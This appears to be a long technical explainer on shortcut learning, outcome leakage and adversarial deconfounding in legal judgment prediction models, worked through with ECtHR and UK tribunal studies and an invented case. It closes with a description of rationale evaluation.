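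- Non-violation: p(t, y) = 2,413/7,100 = 0.340, p(t | y) = 2,413/3,549 = 0.680 and p(t) = 3,017/7,100 = 0.425. The LMI is 0.340 × log(0.680/0.425) = 0.160.
- Violation: p(t, y) = 604/7,100 = 0.085 and p(t | y) = 604/3,551 = 0.170. The LMI is 0.085 × log(0.170/0.425) = −0.078.

On the any-violation task, the final score is the absolute difference between the two values, here 0.238. The program then compares this score with those of all other words by calculating how many standard deviations it lies from the average.

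A hypothetical word that appears in 20 non-violation cases and no violation cases would predict the label perfectly wherever it occurs. Its logarithm (0.69) would be higher than that of "represented" (0.47), but its final score would be only about 0.002, less than a hundredth of the score for "represented", because it occurs in so few cases. The filter therefore favours cues that affect many predictions and can miss reliable ones that affect only a few.

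### The expert's word lists

The expert saw only the words that the trees had selected, which took her far less time than annotating whole cases would have. These are samples of the words that she judged spurious:

| Task | Words judged spurious |
|---|---|
| Any-violation | represented, national, summarised, practising, lawyer |
| Allegation | born, adjourned, detained, noted, investigation, members |
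| Article-violation | stated, could, also, arrested, detained, hearing, investigation |
| Violation-given-allegation | february, march, religious, investigation, letter, damage, group |

The expert's standard is very strict because it requires a word to be usable in legal reasoning by itself. She rejected "religious" because "taken individually it says nothing about the content of a norm", and she considered "freedom" the legally relevant word in "religious freedom". Yet "freedom" alone does not distinguish freedom of religion from freedom of expression or assembly, so probably few words would pass this test if it were applied strictly.

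Some words on the violation-given-allegation list may be there only by chance. The 80 or so Article 9 cases are split almost evenly between violation and non-violation. If a word occurs in ten of them, the probability that all ten have the same outcome by chance is about 0.2%, so about ten of every 5,000 such words would look like perfect predictors. The trees for this task improved slightly as the program removed words, which also suggests that some of the removed words were noise.

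### Where word-level detection fails

Predictors based on single words ignore the phrases in which the words appear. In FEVER, "failed to" is a strong cue for the label "refutes", which accompanies 88% of the phrase's occurrences in the training claims. In a human rights case, "the authorities failed to investigate" and "the applicant failed to appeal" point towards opposite outcomes, but a tree that tests for "failed" treats them alike. A single word can also be ambiguous. The expert's list gives "march" in lower case, next to "february" and "november", so she presumably took it for a month, but in a case about freedom of assembly it might mean a demonstration.

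Other cues are not words that a lawyer can assess. Chen and colleagues found that the most important tokens in LEGAL-BERT's predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "of". The expert could reject "could" and "also", but could not use legal knowledge to tell what drafting habit these words might reflect. Santosh and colleagues used metadata and statistics on the whole dataset, not the trees, to identify the length of the text and the respondent state as distractors.

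The allegation task exposed a different weakness. Removing predictive words barely lowered the trees' accuracy, even after several rounds, because many words identify the topic of a complaint. If the program removes "police", a later tree can use "custody", and after that "officers" or "cell". A small drop in accuracy therefore does not mean that the removed word was unimportant, and the expert sees only the words the trees used before the procedure stopped. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also expect difficulties in languages with many word endings, where one cue may be spread over several forms of a word.

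All four lists depend on one expert's judgement. In a study by Watson and colleagues, two legal reviewers independently judged whether 30 phrases from tribunal cases disclosed the outcome, and they agreed on only 73% of them. The expert would probably have made some decisions differently if she had seen each word in several sentences from the cases, rather than by itself.

Like "detained", "investigation" can be legally relevant. It appears on three of the four lists, although the Court's case law under Article 3 requires states to investigate credible complaints of ill-treatment. In the invented case of Ms K., the prosecutor closed her complaint without interviewing the officers. A model trained to disregard "investigation" may miss part of the reason she should win.

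## How much accuracy comes from text written after the decision?

When Ms K. applies to the Court, nobody has established that the officers beat her. She says they did, the government may answer that she fell, and the medical report may fit both accounts. If the judges believe her, they can state as fact in the published judgment that officers struck her during questioning. A classifier that takes this sentence as input therefore receives the answer to the main dispute.

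This is leakage, meaning that the input contains information that became available only through or after the decision the model has to predict. Leaked text can be legally relevant. A finding that officers beat a detainee is a strong reason to find a violation of Article 3, so a lawyer screening for distractors would be right to keep it. But no such finding was available on the day Ms K. applied, so her lawyer cannot use a score that depends on it to judge how well the model would estimate her chances.

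Santosh and colleagues suspected such an effect in the facts, which Court staff finalise after the decision, but could not measure it because their datasets contain only published texts.

### Forecasting and classifying the same cases

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) separates two tasks that most papers call "prediction": forecasting, which uses text that existed before the decision, and classification, which uses text compiled when the outcome was known. The published scores on both European Court datasets are therefore classification scores, even when the test cases come from later years.

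The European Court of Human Rights publishes some documents before it decides a case, which allows a direct comparison with text written afterward. For about 15 to 20% of applications, often years before the judgment, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions, such as whether cramped prison conditions breached Article 3. Medvedeva and colleagues matched these "communicated cases" to the later judgments and admissibility decisions. They trained one set of models on the early documents and another on the final facts of the same cases, and tested both on cases from the following year. The scores below are macro-F1, with the early documents first and the final facts second.

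| Test year | Linear SVM | Hierarchical BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 64 / 75 | 66 / 82 | 58 / 82 |
| 2017 | 65 / 78 | 66 / 84 | 64 / 84 |
| 2018 | 66 / 78 | 67 / 83 | 64 / 86 |
| 2019 | 65 / 79 | 64 / 92 | 60 / 90 |
| 2020 | 61 / 62 | 60 / 56 | 57 / 57 |

From 2016 to 2019, the models scored 11 to 30 points lower on the early documents than on the final facts. Both transformers beat the SVM on the final facts in each of those years, but on the early documents the hierarchical BERT was about level with the SVM and LEGAL-BERT was behind. For 2019, the SVM forecast 67% of outcomes correctly, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

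Text length does not explain the difference. The final facts average 2,000 words and the early documents 1,800. When the researchers cut sentences from the middle of the final facts to match the length of the early documents, the SVM scored 83 for 2019 and 77 for 2018, about as well as before.

Other differences between the documents make it hard to attribute the whole gap to rewritten facts. An early document gives only the applicant's side, whereas the final facts also draw on the government's reply, which is legitimate evidence. A model without that reply should do worse. The non-violation class also includes inadmissible cases, so a model trained on final facts could gain by recognising the type of document, as with the 2019 dataset, which the early documents do not reveal. LEGAL-BERT still scored 90 for 2019, although it read at most the first 512 tokens, where Medvedeva and colleagues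 expect mainly procedure and the applicant's background. It seems unlikely that it could have assessed the merits from that text.

For 2020, the hierarchical BERT trained on final facts recognised 92% of the non-violation cases but only 38% of the violation cases. A change in some surface feature of violation judgments could explain these one-sided errors. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in length, vocabulary, respondent states and format, found none, and called the year an anomaly.

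Even the early documents are more orderly than what a lawyer has at the start, since the Court writes them and its questions indicate how it characterises the complaint. Medvedeva and colleagues cite an experiment in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The best weighted F1 was 52 from the complaint alone and rose to 70 with codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations.

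### Predicting the facts before the judgment

Before a trial, the parties have evidence, but the judge has not yet decided which facts it proves. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studies this step in 657 Chinese civil cases. In one case, a landlord demanded rent for June 2023, and the tenant produced a notice giving 31 May as the moving-out date. The judge found that the tenant had not left before 7 July. A model given this finding no longer has to weigh the notice.

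Liu and colleagues asked language models whether the court had supported each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. Four general-purpose models averaged 46.7% accuracy when given the list of evidence, 48.2% when given the evidence plus facts they had first predicted themselves, and 50.5% when given the judge's facts. Always answering "fully" would be right for 38.7% of the claims.

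Using evidence instead of the judge's facts causes a loss of 3.7 percentage points. The paper gives this loss as 7.42%, which is a relative figure. Predicting the facts first recovers 1.4 points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, lost 5.1 and 5.6 points.

These losses are much smaller than those in the European Court experiment, probably in part because the models had not been trained to link the wording of judgments to outcomes. The evidence lists may contain leakage too, because they came from the published judgments, where the court had already summarised the evidence. However, the detail lost in summarising would make prediction harder.

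Using only text written before the decision would not remove every shortcut. In cases with evidence from both sides, GPT-4o was right on 48.8% of the claims when the plaintiff's evidence came first and 42.2% when the defendant's did. The order of the evidence has no legal meaning, but it had a larger effect on GPT-4o than the judge's findings did.

### Leakage in UK Employment Tribunal judgments

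Researchers can rarely obtain large numbers of documents written before the decision, so Watson and colleagues looked for leakage in the judgments themselves in a study published in July 2026. It covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often decides several claims, so a worker may win on unpaid wages and lose on unfair dismissal.

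The models read a short description of one claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens, rather than the whole judgment. The language model DeepSeek had extracted the claim descriptions. An earlier project had generated the summaries, with instructions to leave out the outcome. The models classified each claim as "win", "loss" or "other", where "other" covers results such as an order for more evidence. A language model assigned labels to the 32,030 training claims, and an expert who read the full judgments assigned them to the 1,128 test claims. No judgment contributed claims to both sets.

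Two PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the test outcomes from the same short texts. They were also asked to mark texts that explicitly revealed the outcome, for example by stating that a claim "was struck out". At least one student marked each of 289 claims (25.6%), despite the instructions for the summaries. The remaining claims may still contain subtler hints of the outcome.

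The best classifier was a linear model over trigrams (three-word sequences). Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek to identify which of the model's 5,000 trigrams plausibly disclosed a result. It flagged 200, including "sought to amend" and "claimant failed to". The researchers then ran three interventions using this list.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trigram model | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 flagged trigrams only | 56.07 |
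| Flagged trigrams masked at test time | 60.85 |
| Flagged trigrams masked before retraining | 61.62 |
| DeepSeek, prompted with five examples | 54 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, prompted without examples | 47 |

Training on the flagged trigrams alone tests whether they contain enough information to predict outcomes. It cannot show that the full model uses them, since that model can also use 4,800 others. Masking them at test time checks whether the trained model depends on them. Masking them before retraining shows how well a new model predicts outcomes without them, but not whether it relies on legally relevant information.

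Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but can still extract "genuine legal signals" without them. They recommend auditing published judgments for leakage rather than abandoning them as data.

### How strong is the evidence of reliance?

Masking at test time lowers the score by only 1.4 points. In accuracy, a drop of that size would be about 16 of the 1,128 claims. That is about one standard error for an accuracy score on that many claims, although testing both versions on the same claims reduces the noise. The result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of such a model as "relying heavily" on a few phrases. The flagged trigrams tend to have larger coefficients than the rest, but a phrase with a large coefficient changes few predictions if it is rare.

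The small drop may also understate the reliance on leakage. Trigrams overlap, so masking "claimant failed to" can leave "failed to establish" in place if DeepSeek did not flag it. Leakage may matter a great deal for a minority of claims. If the whole loss fell on the 289 claims with visible leakage, the loss on those claims would be roughly 5.5 points. Separate masked scores for these claims and the others would show whether the loss is concentrated there.

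The list itself is unreliable. Two legal reviewers checked 30 trigrams, 10 from each of DeepSeek's three categories: explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage. DeepSeek's labels matched those of one reviewer, a law professor, on 53% of the trigrams and those of the other, a PhD candidate, on 67%. Since DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, answering "leakage" every time would also have matched it on 67%. Watson and colleagues argue that their experiments need good coverage of the strongest cues, not a precise list. But the reviewers checked only 10 unflagged trigrams, which gives little evidence of how many leaking phrases remain among the other 4,800.

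Some flagged phrases would also appear in documents from before the decision. "Unauthorised deduction from", one of the strongest signs of a win, begins the name of a type of wage claim. A worker would use it on the claim form, and it may predict a win because such claims often succeed. "Respondents failed to" could introduce a tribunal's finding or a complaint that the employer failed to pay.

The model trained on the flagged trigrams alone scored a macro-F1 of 56. A program that gave the right answer for all 289 claims with visible leakage and answered "loss" for every other claim would score about 51, if both groups had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The flagged trigrams therefore probably also carry information about claims in which the students saw no leakage, which could be subtler leakage or simply the type of claim. Training another model on 200 unflagged trigrams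 of similar frequency would show how unusual the score of 56 is.

Almost all the standard classifiers scored higher on the claims with visible leakage. These claims might be easier to predict anyway. For example, a late claim is simple to decide and likely to contain the words "struck out". But the model that used only single words did no better on the leaking claims, which is some evidence against this explanation, because easier claims should have been easier for that model too. Watson and colleagues attribute this model's result to phrases such as "judgment for claimant", whose meaning depends on the combination of words. That is plausible, but single words such as "dismissed" can also reveal an outcome.

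The best models may have beaten the students because they had learned from 32,000 claims how often each type succeeds, while the students' instructions gave no such rates. Leakage is a less likely explanation, since the students saw the same revealing phrases. DeepSeek without examples scored below the students, although the paper says that all the models scored above them.

### Does accuracy after masking reflect legal substance?

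The retrained model lost only 0.65 points, so it can do nearly as well without the 200 trigrams, but the cues it used instead may not be legal reasons. The cleaned baseline kept its score while its texts still contained the opening formula, and the tribunal model could likewise have switched to phrases that reveal the outcome but that the audit missed. Masking removes only the phrases on the list, whereas adversarial training tries to remove a cue from the model's internal representation.

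The tribunal study also provides little evidence about fine-tuned transformers such as LEGAL-BERT. Its transformer was a frozen encoder that turned each text into a fixed vector for an SVM to classify, so training on tribunal outcomes never changed how the transformer represented the text. The three interventions used only the linear trigram model.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that larger models can depend much more on leaked words. It tested nine language models on court records from five countries. The tasks included naming the type of court or the form of a document, and the answer was often printed in the text. A program that only searched for the possible answers classified 96% of the Dutch documents correctly. When Ovcharov masked these words in six tests, eight of the nine models lost 7 to 21 points on average, and one fell from 99.8% to 52.3% on the Dutch documents,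 where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within one point of its original score in five of the six tests.

Larger drops are expected when the text contains the answer itself, so these figures do not carry over to predicting outcomes. But the drop varies between models, so the 1.4-point drop for one linear classifier cannot be assumed to hold for other architectures. Ovcharov treats accuracy after masking as an upper limit on what a model does beyond looking up the answer, because structural cues such as case-number prefixes remain. The same caution applies to the 61.62 in the tribunal study.

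Ovcharov also tested outcome prediction on French decisions, mostly from the country's highest civil and criminal court, using only the facts. The best model picked the correct outcome out of seven in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for always picking the most common one. That court reviews how lower courts applied the law, which makes its decisions particularly hard to predict from the facts.

### When the model has already read the judgment

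Masking a text cannot remove what a language model learned about the case in training. Judgments are public, and Watson and colleagues warn that a large language model's training data may include the test cases, along with later judgments and commentary that refer to them. If Ms K.'s case became well known, a model could reproduce its outcome from a newspaper report instead of predicting it. In the tribunal study, prompted DeepSeek scored below the trained classifiers, so any such memorization gave it little visible help.

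A model can have memorised a case without relying on that memory to answer questions about it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about the legal rules that American cases stand for. Given only a case's citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right rule 74.4% of the time. Yet disguising the cases in the full passage lowered the accuracy of models designed for multiple-choice questions by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. The passage evidently contained enough information for the models to answer without recognising the case. The facts of a human rights complaint determine its outcome less clearly, so memory could matter more there.

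Another check compares a model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ends. All nine of Ovcharov's models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. Two of them could not have seen any decision from 2025, yet they lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, within the range of the other seven. If the models had relied on remembered decisions, these two should have lost more, so the general decline more likely reflects changes in the decisions.

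In early experiments for *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found that models had memorised European Court cases, especially much-discussed ones. They therefore tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases published since April 2025. It was right in 77% of the 22 cases evaluated with two of the prompts and 82% with a third, while always answering "violation" would also give 77%. The model had also been given a list of the precedents that the Court cites in its reasoning, which nobody would have before the judgment.

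This test used only 22 cases, too few to detect a modest ability to predict outcomes. GPT-5.4 may also have remembered some outcomes, because its training data runs to the end of August 2025 and may include about half of the 30 cases that Raina and colleagues collected. With older models, more of the cases would postdate the training data, but the results would be less informative about current systems.

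## How does adversarial deconfounding work?

Once a lawyer has identified the distractors, Santosh and colleagues mostly leave them in the texts and change how the model learns, so that its internal summary of a case contains as little information as possible about the respondent state, the length of the text or words such as "represented". They call this adversarial training, a term also used for a quite different technique.

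### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In the other technique, the adversary is a program that alters the input. Raj and Devi (2023) applied it to the any-violation task in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*. Their program finds the words that matter most to a model's prediction and replaces them with near-synonyms, such as "faulted" for "failed", until the prediction changes. LEGAL-BERT's accuracy was 83% on the original European Court cases and 36% on altered ones. After further training on original and altered texts, all with the correct labels, it reached 64% on altered cases.

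Training a model on texts in which a few words have been replaced with synonyms makes it less sensitive to word choice. This training does not target shortcuts such as text length and respondent state, because the replacements leave both unchanged.

Adversarial deconfounding adds an adversary, an extra classifier called a discriminator, that predicts a distractor from the model's internal representation. Training improves the discriminator while changing the representation to make the discriminator's predictions worse. The texts themselves are not altered.

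### From images to word lists to judgments

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* for models that learn from one collection of images and then classify another. In one experiment, a network learned from labelled, computer-generated numbers and then read unlabelled photographs of house numbers. An extra classifier predicted which collection an image came from, and training pushed the network to represent the two collections similarly. Accuracy on the photographs rose from 86.7% to 90.5%.

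In *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) used the same technique to list words that predict an outcome but are unrelated to known confounders. For example, they searched 141,753 Stanford course descriptions for words associated with high enrolment, regardless of subject, level or timetable. An ordinary regression chose words like "programming", "chemical" and "prerequisites", which mainly identify the subject or the level. One part of the adversarial model predicted enrolment from an encoding of the description, while other parts predicted the subject, the level and the remaining confounders from the same encoding. The adversarial model's top words included "future", "eating", "guest" and "project".

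On the course descriptions, the adversarial word lists improved predictions more than the lists from any other method tested. On a dataset of consumer complaints, a non-adversarial method from the same paper did best.

Santosh and colleagues adapt this approach to court judgments to build a better classifier rather than a list of words. Their vocabulary distractors are words in the text itself, whereas Pryzant and colleagues controlled for facts recorded outside the text, such as a product's price.

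### Encoder, classifier and discriminators

The encoder is the hierarchical model described earlier, from LEGAL-BERT up to the document vector. It compresses the facts of a case into 400 numbers. The outcome classifier is a small network with 100 hidden units that predicts the outcome from this vector. Each discriminator is a similar small network that reads the same vector but predicts a distractor:

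- The country discriminator chooses one respondent state from all those in the data. For Ms K., the right answer is the state whose police arrested her.
- The length discriminator predicts how many sentences the text has. It chooses between bins, for example 41 to 60 sentences, instead of giving an exact number.
- The vocabulary discriminator gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each word on the expert's list, because one text can contain several of them. The any-violation task has eight such words, so it gives eight answers per case.

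The discriminators need no further work from the expert, since a program can count sentences and look for words. The respondent state comes from the Court's metadata. LexGLUE omits this information, so Santosh and colleagues used an enriched copy of the dataset.

The discriminators are not used to predict outcomes, so they can be removed after training. The remaining model has the same structure as the cleaned baseline.

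### The two-part objective

Let x be the facts of a case, F(x) the document vector that the encoder computes from them, C the outcome classifier, and y_c the correct outcome. For each distractor k, let D_k be the discriminator that predicts it and y_k the distractor's correct value, such as the actual respondent state. The loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

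Training adjusts the parameters of each discriminator to minimise

L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

and the parameters of the encoder and the outcome classifier to minimise

L(C(F(x)), y_c) − Σ λ_k L(D_k(F(x)), y_k)

where Σ adds up the terms for all the distractors. The first term of the second expression rewards correct outcome predictions. The minus sign means that the encoder also does better when the discriminators do worse. The weight λ_k sets how much hiding distractor k counts relative to predicting the outcome.

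Suppose one encoder gives an outcome loss of 0.40 and a country loss of 0.5, while another gives 0.45 and 2.0. The second predicts outcomes slightly less well but hides the country much better. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 0.35 and 0.25, so training favours the second. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.395 and 0.43, and training favours the first.

The discriminators have to keep learning throughout training. If a discriminator were fixed, the encoder could store the country in a new form that the discriminator misclassifies but the outcome classifier can still use. A discriminator that is always wrong is also a bad sign, because reversing a consistently wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one. Ideally, training ends with a document vector from which even a well-trained discriminator can do no better than guess from overall frequencies.

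### How gradient reversal trains all the parts at once

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases, and moves the parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The two objectives pull the encoder and the discriminators in opposite directions, so one could update them in turn. Ganin and Lempitsky avoided this by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the extra classifier. One training step then works as follows:

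1. The encoder computes the document vector. The outcome classifier receives it directly, and the discriminators receive it through the reversal layer, which leaves it unchanged.
2. The program adds up the losses of the outcome classifier and the discriminators.
3. It works backwards from this total to calculate the gradients. The outcome classifier and the discriminators receive ordinary gradients, so each gets better at its own prediction.
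4. Where a discriminator's gradient passes back into the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies it by −λ. This changes the encoder in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

Take a single parameter in the encoder, with invented numbers. The gradient of the outcome loss is 0.4, the gradient of the country discriminator's loss is 0.5, and λ is 0.5. The encoder receives

0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

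Both original gradients are positive, so lowering this parameter would improve the predictions of both the outcome and the country. This would be expected if the parameter helps carry information about the country that also predicts the outcome. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program still lowers the parameter, but by 0.015 instead of 0.04. If λ were 1, the encoder would receive a gradient of −0.1, and the program would raise the parameter even though this would make the outcome prediction worse.

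If the discriminator's gradient were −0.5 instead, lowering the parameter would improve the outcome prediction and make the country harder to predict. With λ = 0.5, the encoder's gradient would be 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, so reversal would lower the parameter faster.

Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ from 0 to 1 during training, because an untrained discriminator's gradients are mostly noise. λ reached 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. Santosh and colleagues do not report their values of λ or whether they changed them during training.

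### A weight that appears twice

Santosh and colleagues also combine the two objectives into a single formula, in which all the parts minimise

L(C(F(x)), y_c) + Σ λ_k L(D_k(GRL(F(x))), y_k)

where GRL is the gradient reversal layer. But they also describe the layer as multiplying gradients by −λ. Taken literally, this applies the weight twice, so the encoder in the example would receive 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275.

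Earlier work applies the weight λ in only one place. Ganin and Lempitsky apply it in the gradient reversal layer. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer version of their paper, applies it to the discriminator's loss, and the layer only changes the gradient's sign. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but weighting the loss also scales down the discriminator's updates. Pryzant and colleagues use no adjustable weight, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

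| Version | Weight on the discriminator's loss | Layer multiplies by | Encoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganin and Lempitsky | 1 | −λ | 0.15 |
| *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* | λ | −1 | 0.15 |
| Pryzant and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Santosh and colleagues, combined formula | λ | −λ | 0.275 |

The two-part objective shows that Santosh and colleagues intended the encoder to receive the outcome gradient minus λ times the discriminator's gradient. Dropping λ_k from the combined formula would achieve this, as would having the gradient reversal layer multiply by −1. The mistake may be only in the notation and not in the code that produced the results. If the code did apply the weight twice, a λ of 0.1 would act like 0.01 on the encoder, and the models would hide the distractors much less than intended.

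### Why paragraph numbers were simply deleted

Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers before training and used discriminators for the other distractors. They don't explain this choice, but there are good reasons to delete the numbers. A program can find them easily, deleting them removes none of the facts of the case, and the model can't use numbers it never receives.

The respondent state is much harder to delete, because place names and other details also reveal it. Length can't be deleted as a word can, and cutting long cases down to the length of short ones would throw away facts. Deleting a word such as "investigation" would damage sentences that matter to the case.

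A discriminator can also help remove indirect traces of a distractor. If the document vector encodes that a text contains "practising", a discriminator can predict that the text probably contains "represented" too. The encoder therefore has to suppress the rest of the opening formula as well to hide "represented". Deleting only that word would leave the other clues in place. However, the encoder still receives every distractor as input, and training may not fully remove information about them from the document vector.

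### The six models

Santosh and colleagues trained six variants for each of the four tasks:

| Variant | Name in the paper | Paragraph numbers | Discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | baseline | Kept | None |
| Cleaned baseline | paraRem | Deleted | None |
| Country model | gradCou | Deleted | Country |
| Length model | gradLen | Deleted | Length |
| Vocabulary model | gradVocab | Deleted | Vocabulary |
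| Fully deconfounded model | gradAll | Deleted | All three |

The cleaned baseline is the right comparison for the last four models, because they differ from it only in their discriminators. Comparing them with the original baseline would mix the effect of adversarial training with the effect of deleting the numbers.

The design has no control for the general effect of adding a discriminator. Reversed gradients disturb the encoder's training, and this might change which passages the model uses, regardless of what the discriminator predicts. A discriminator trained to predict a randomly assigned label for each case would have tested this.

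Santosh and colleagues used the F1 score on the development cases to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. These cases probably contain many of the same shortcuts as the training cases, so relying on this score may favour versions of the model that still use distractors.

### From hidden distractors to relevant passages

Santosh and colleagues hypothesise that a model whose representation does not encode the distractors will focus more on the parts of the text that experts consider relevant. The outcome classifier cannot use information missing from the document vector, so it has to predict the outcome from something else, and the events of the case are an obvious candidate.

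However, the classifier may come to rely on another shortcut. A survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), cites a study by Li and colleagues in which reducing one shortcut made models depend more on others. The any-violation task strongly encourages this, because recognising inadmissible cases still improves the models' predictions, and hiding length and eight words leaves other signs of inadmissibility. Santosh and colleagues suspect that their models shifted partly to distractors the researchers had not identified.

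Hiding a distractor can also remove legally relevant information. Santosh and colleagues mention that some complaints, such as those about overcrowded prisons, are typical of particular states. A document vector that records the overcrowding therefore helps the discriminator predict the state. Training then pushes the encoder to drop this information, even though overcrowding may be the reason for a violation.

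The two goals can even be incompatible. If a model predicted every outcome in the any-violation training set correctly, its document vector would have to encode the outcome. A discriminator could then predict whether the text contains "represented" by answering "yes" for non-violation cases and "no" for violation cases. It would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no". A model must therefore get some outcomes wrong to hide this word completely.

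Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, analyse this problem. Their goal is a model whose prediction would stay the same if someone changed the distractor and left everything else as it was. Researchers rarely have such pairs of texts, so they enforce a statistical condition that they can check in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on how the data came about:

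- If the text influences the label, and a confounder links the label to the distractor, the predictions should be independent of the distractor across all cases.
- If the label influences the text, the predictions should be independent of the distractor among cases with the same label.

Santosh and colleagues' discriminators enforce independence across all cases. The second condition seems more suitable for "represented", because the opening formula results from the Court's decision that an application is inadmissible. One could enforce this condition by training separate discriminators for violation and non-violation cases. A perfect outcome classifier could meet it, because its predictions are the same for all cases within each group. The choice is less clear for other distractors. For example, a missed deadline can both shorten a text and lead to rejection, which is closer to the first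 situation. According to Veitch and colleagues, enforcing the wrong condition may fail to produce the desired behaviour or discard more information than necessary.

Even if a model meets the right condition, it may still use the distractor in some cases. For example, it might raise the probability of a violation for one state's prison cases and lower it for that state's property cases. These effects could cancel out, making its predictions look independent of the state overall, but changing the respondent state in Ms K.'s case could still change her result.

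Removing a confounder from the document vector may not improve agreement with legal experts, because that agreement depends on which passages influence the prediction. To remove information about a text's length, for instance, the encoder may have to detect the length and cancel its effect. An explanation method could then still give high scores to legally irrelevant tokens.

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained a transformer to classify social media posts for hate speech and measured how well the words it relied on matched those that annotators had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain classifier scored 0.55. In separate tests, adding an adversarial discriminator for the demographic group that a post targets raised this to 0.56, and training the model directly on the annotators'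 markings raised it to 0.58. Elsewhere the paper also gives 0.56 for the plain classifier, so the gain from the discriminator may be only noise.

The discriminator did reduce the largest difference in this score between demographic groups, from 0.058 to 0.036. Adversarial training can therefore make explanations more even across groups without bringing them noticeably closer to human judgement. This result may not hold for legal texts, because short posts are very different from court judgments and the target group may distract a model less than the opening formula of an inadmissible case does.

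## Did deconfounding bring models closer to the passages an expert marks?

Santosh and colleagues tested whether deconfounded models rely more on legally relevant paragraphs. For each case, they compared the paragraphs that a legal expert had marked, called gold rationales, with those that contributed most to the model's prediction.

No expert marks existed for the any-violation task, so the expert on the team read 50 cases, 25 each from the development and test sets, and highlighted every paragraph she thought pointed towards a violation. One passage of the paper gives 50 cases per set, but the sampling procedure yields 25 (two violation cases for each of ten articles, plus five inadmissible cases).

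For the other three tasks, the researchers used 50 test cases that a different expert had marked for Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues in 2021, selecting the paragraphs that "clearly" indicated an allegation under a given article.

### From word scores to paragraph scores

Integrated gradients is a method for estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction. It compares the real text with a blank one, for example a text made only of padding tokens, and follows the model's output along a straight path from one to the other. If M is the model's output, x the numbers that represent the real text and x′ those that represent the blank one, the score of input i is

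(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path as α rises from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real text). Take a toy model that multiplies two inputs, one for "officers" and one for "struck", each 0 in the blank text and 1 in the real one. The gradient for "officers" equals the current value of "struck", which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path and so averages 0.5. The same is true in reverse, so each word scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full rise in the output from 0 to 1. The gradient at the real text alone can mislead, because once a prediction is nearly certain, small changes to the input hardly affect it, even changes to the words that made it certain.

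Experts mark paragraphs, so the researchers had to combine the word scores. For a paragraph of n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, they computed

(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / √n

Squaring the token scores gives a few high-scoring tokens more weight than many moderate ones. A paragraph of 25 tokens, with one scoring 0.5 and the rest zero, gets 0.25/5 = 0.050. A paragraph of 100 tokens, with 16 scoring 0.1 and the rest zero, gets only 0.16/10 = 0.016, although its token scores add up to more than three times as much. The formula corrects only partly for length. If all tokens have the same score, a paragraph four times as long still gets twice the paragraph score.

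### Precision@Oracle on an invented case

The number of relevant paragraphs varies between cases, so a fixed cut-off such as the top five would not suit all of them. Precision@Oracle takes the cut-off from the expert. If she marked k paragraphs, it takes the k paragraphs with the highest model scores and reports the share of them that she also marked. In an invented version of Ms K.'s case, the facts have ten paragraphs, and the expert marks three:

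| Paragraph | Content | Expert's mark | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms K.'s nationality, age and job | | 0.050 |
| 2 | The demonstration | | 0.012 |
| 3 | Her arrest | | 0.021 |
| 4 | The beating during questioning | Yes | 0.044 |
| 5 | Her release | | 0.006 |
| 6 | A doctor's record of her bruises | Yes | 0.016 |
| 7 | Her complaint to the prosecutor | | 0.009 |
| 8 | The officers' written denial | | 0.018 |
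| 9 | The prosecutor's decision to close the file | Yes | 0.031 |
| 10 | The dates of her appeals | | 0.008 |

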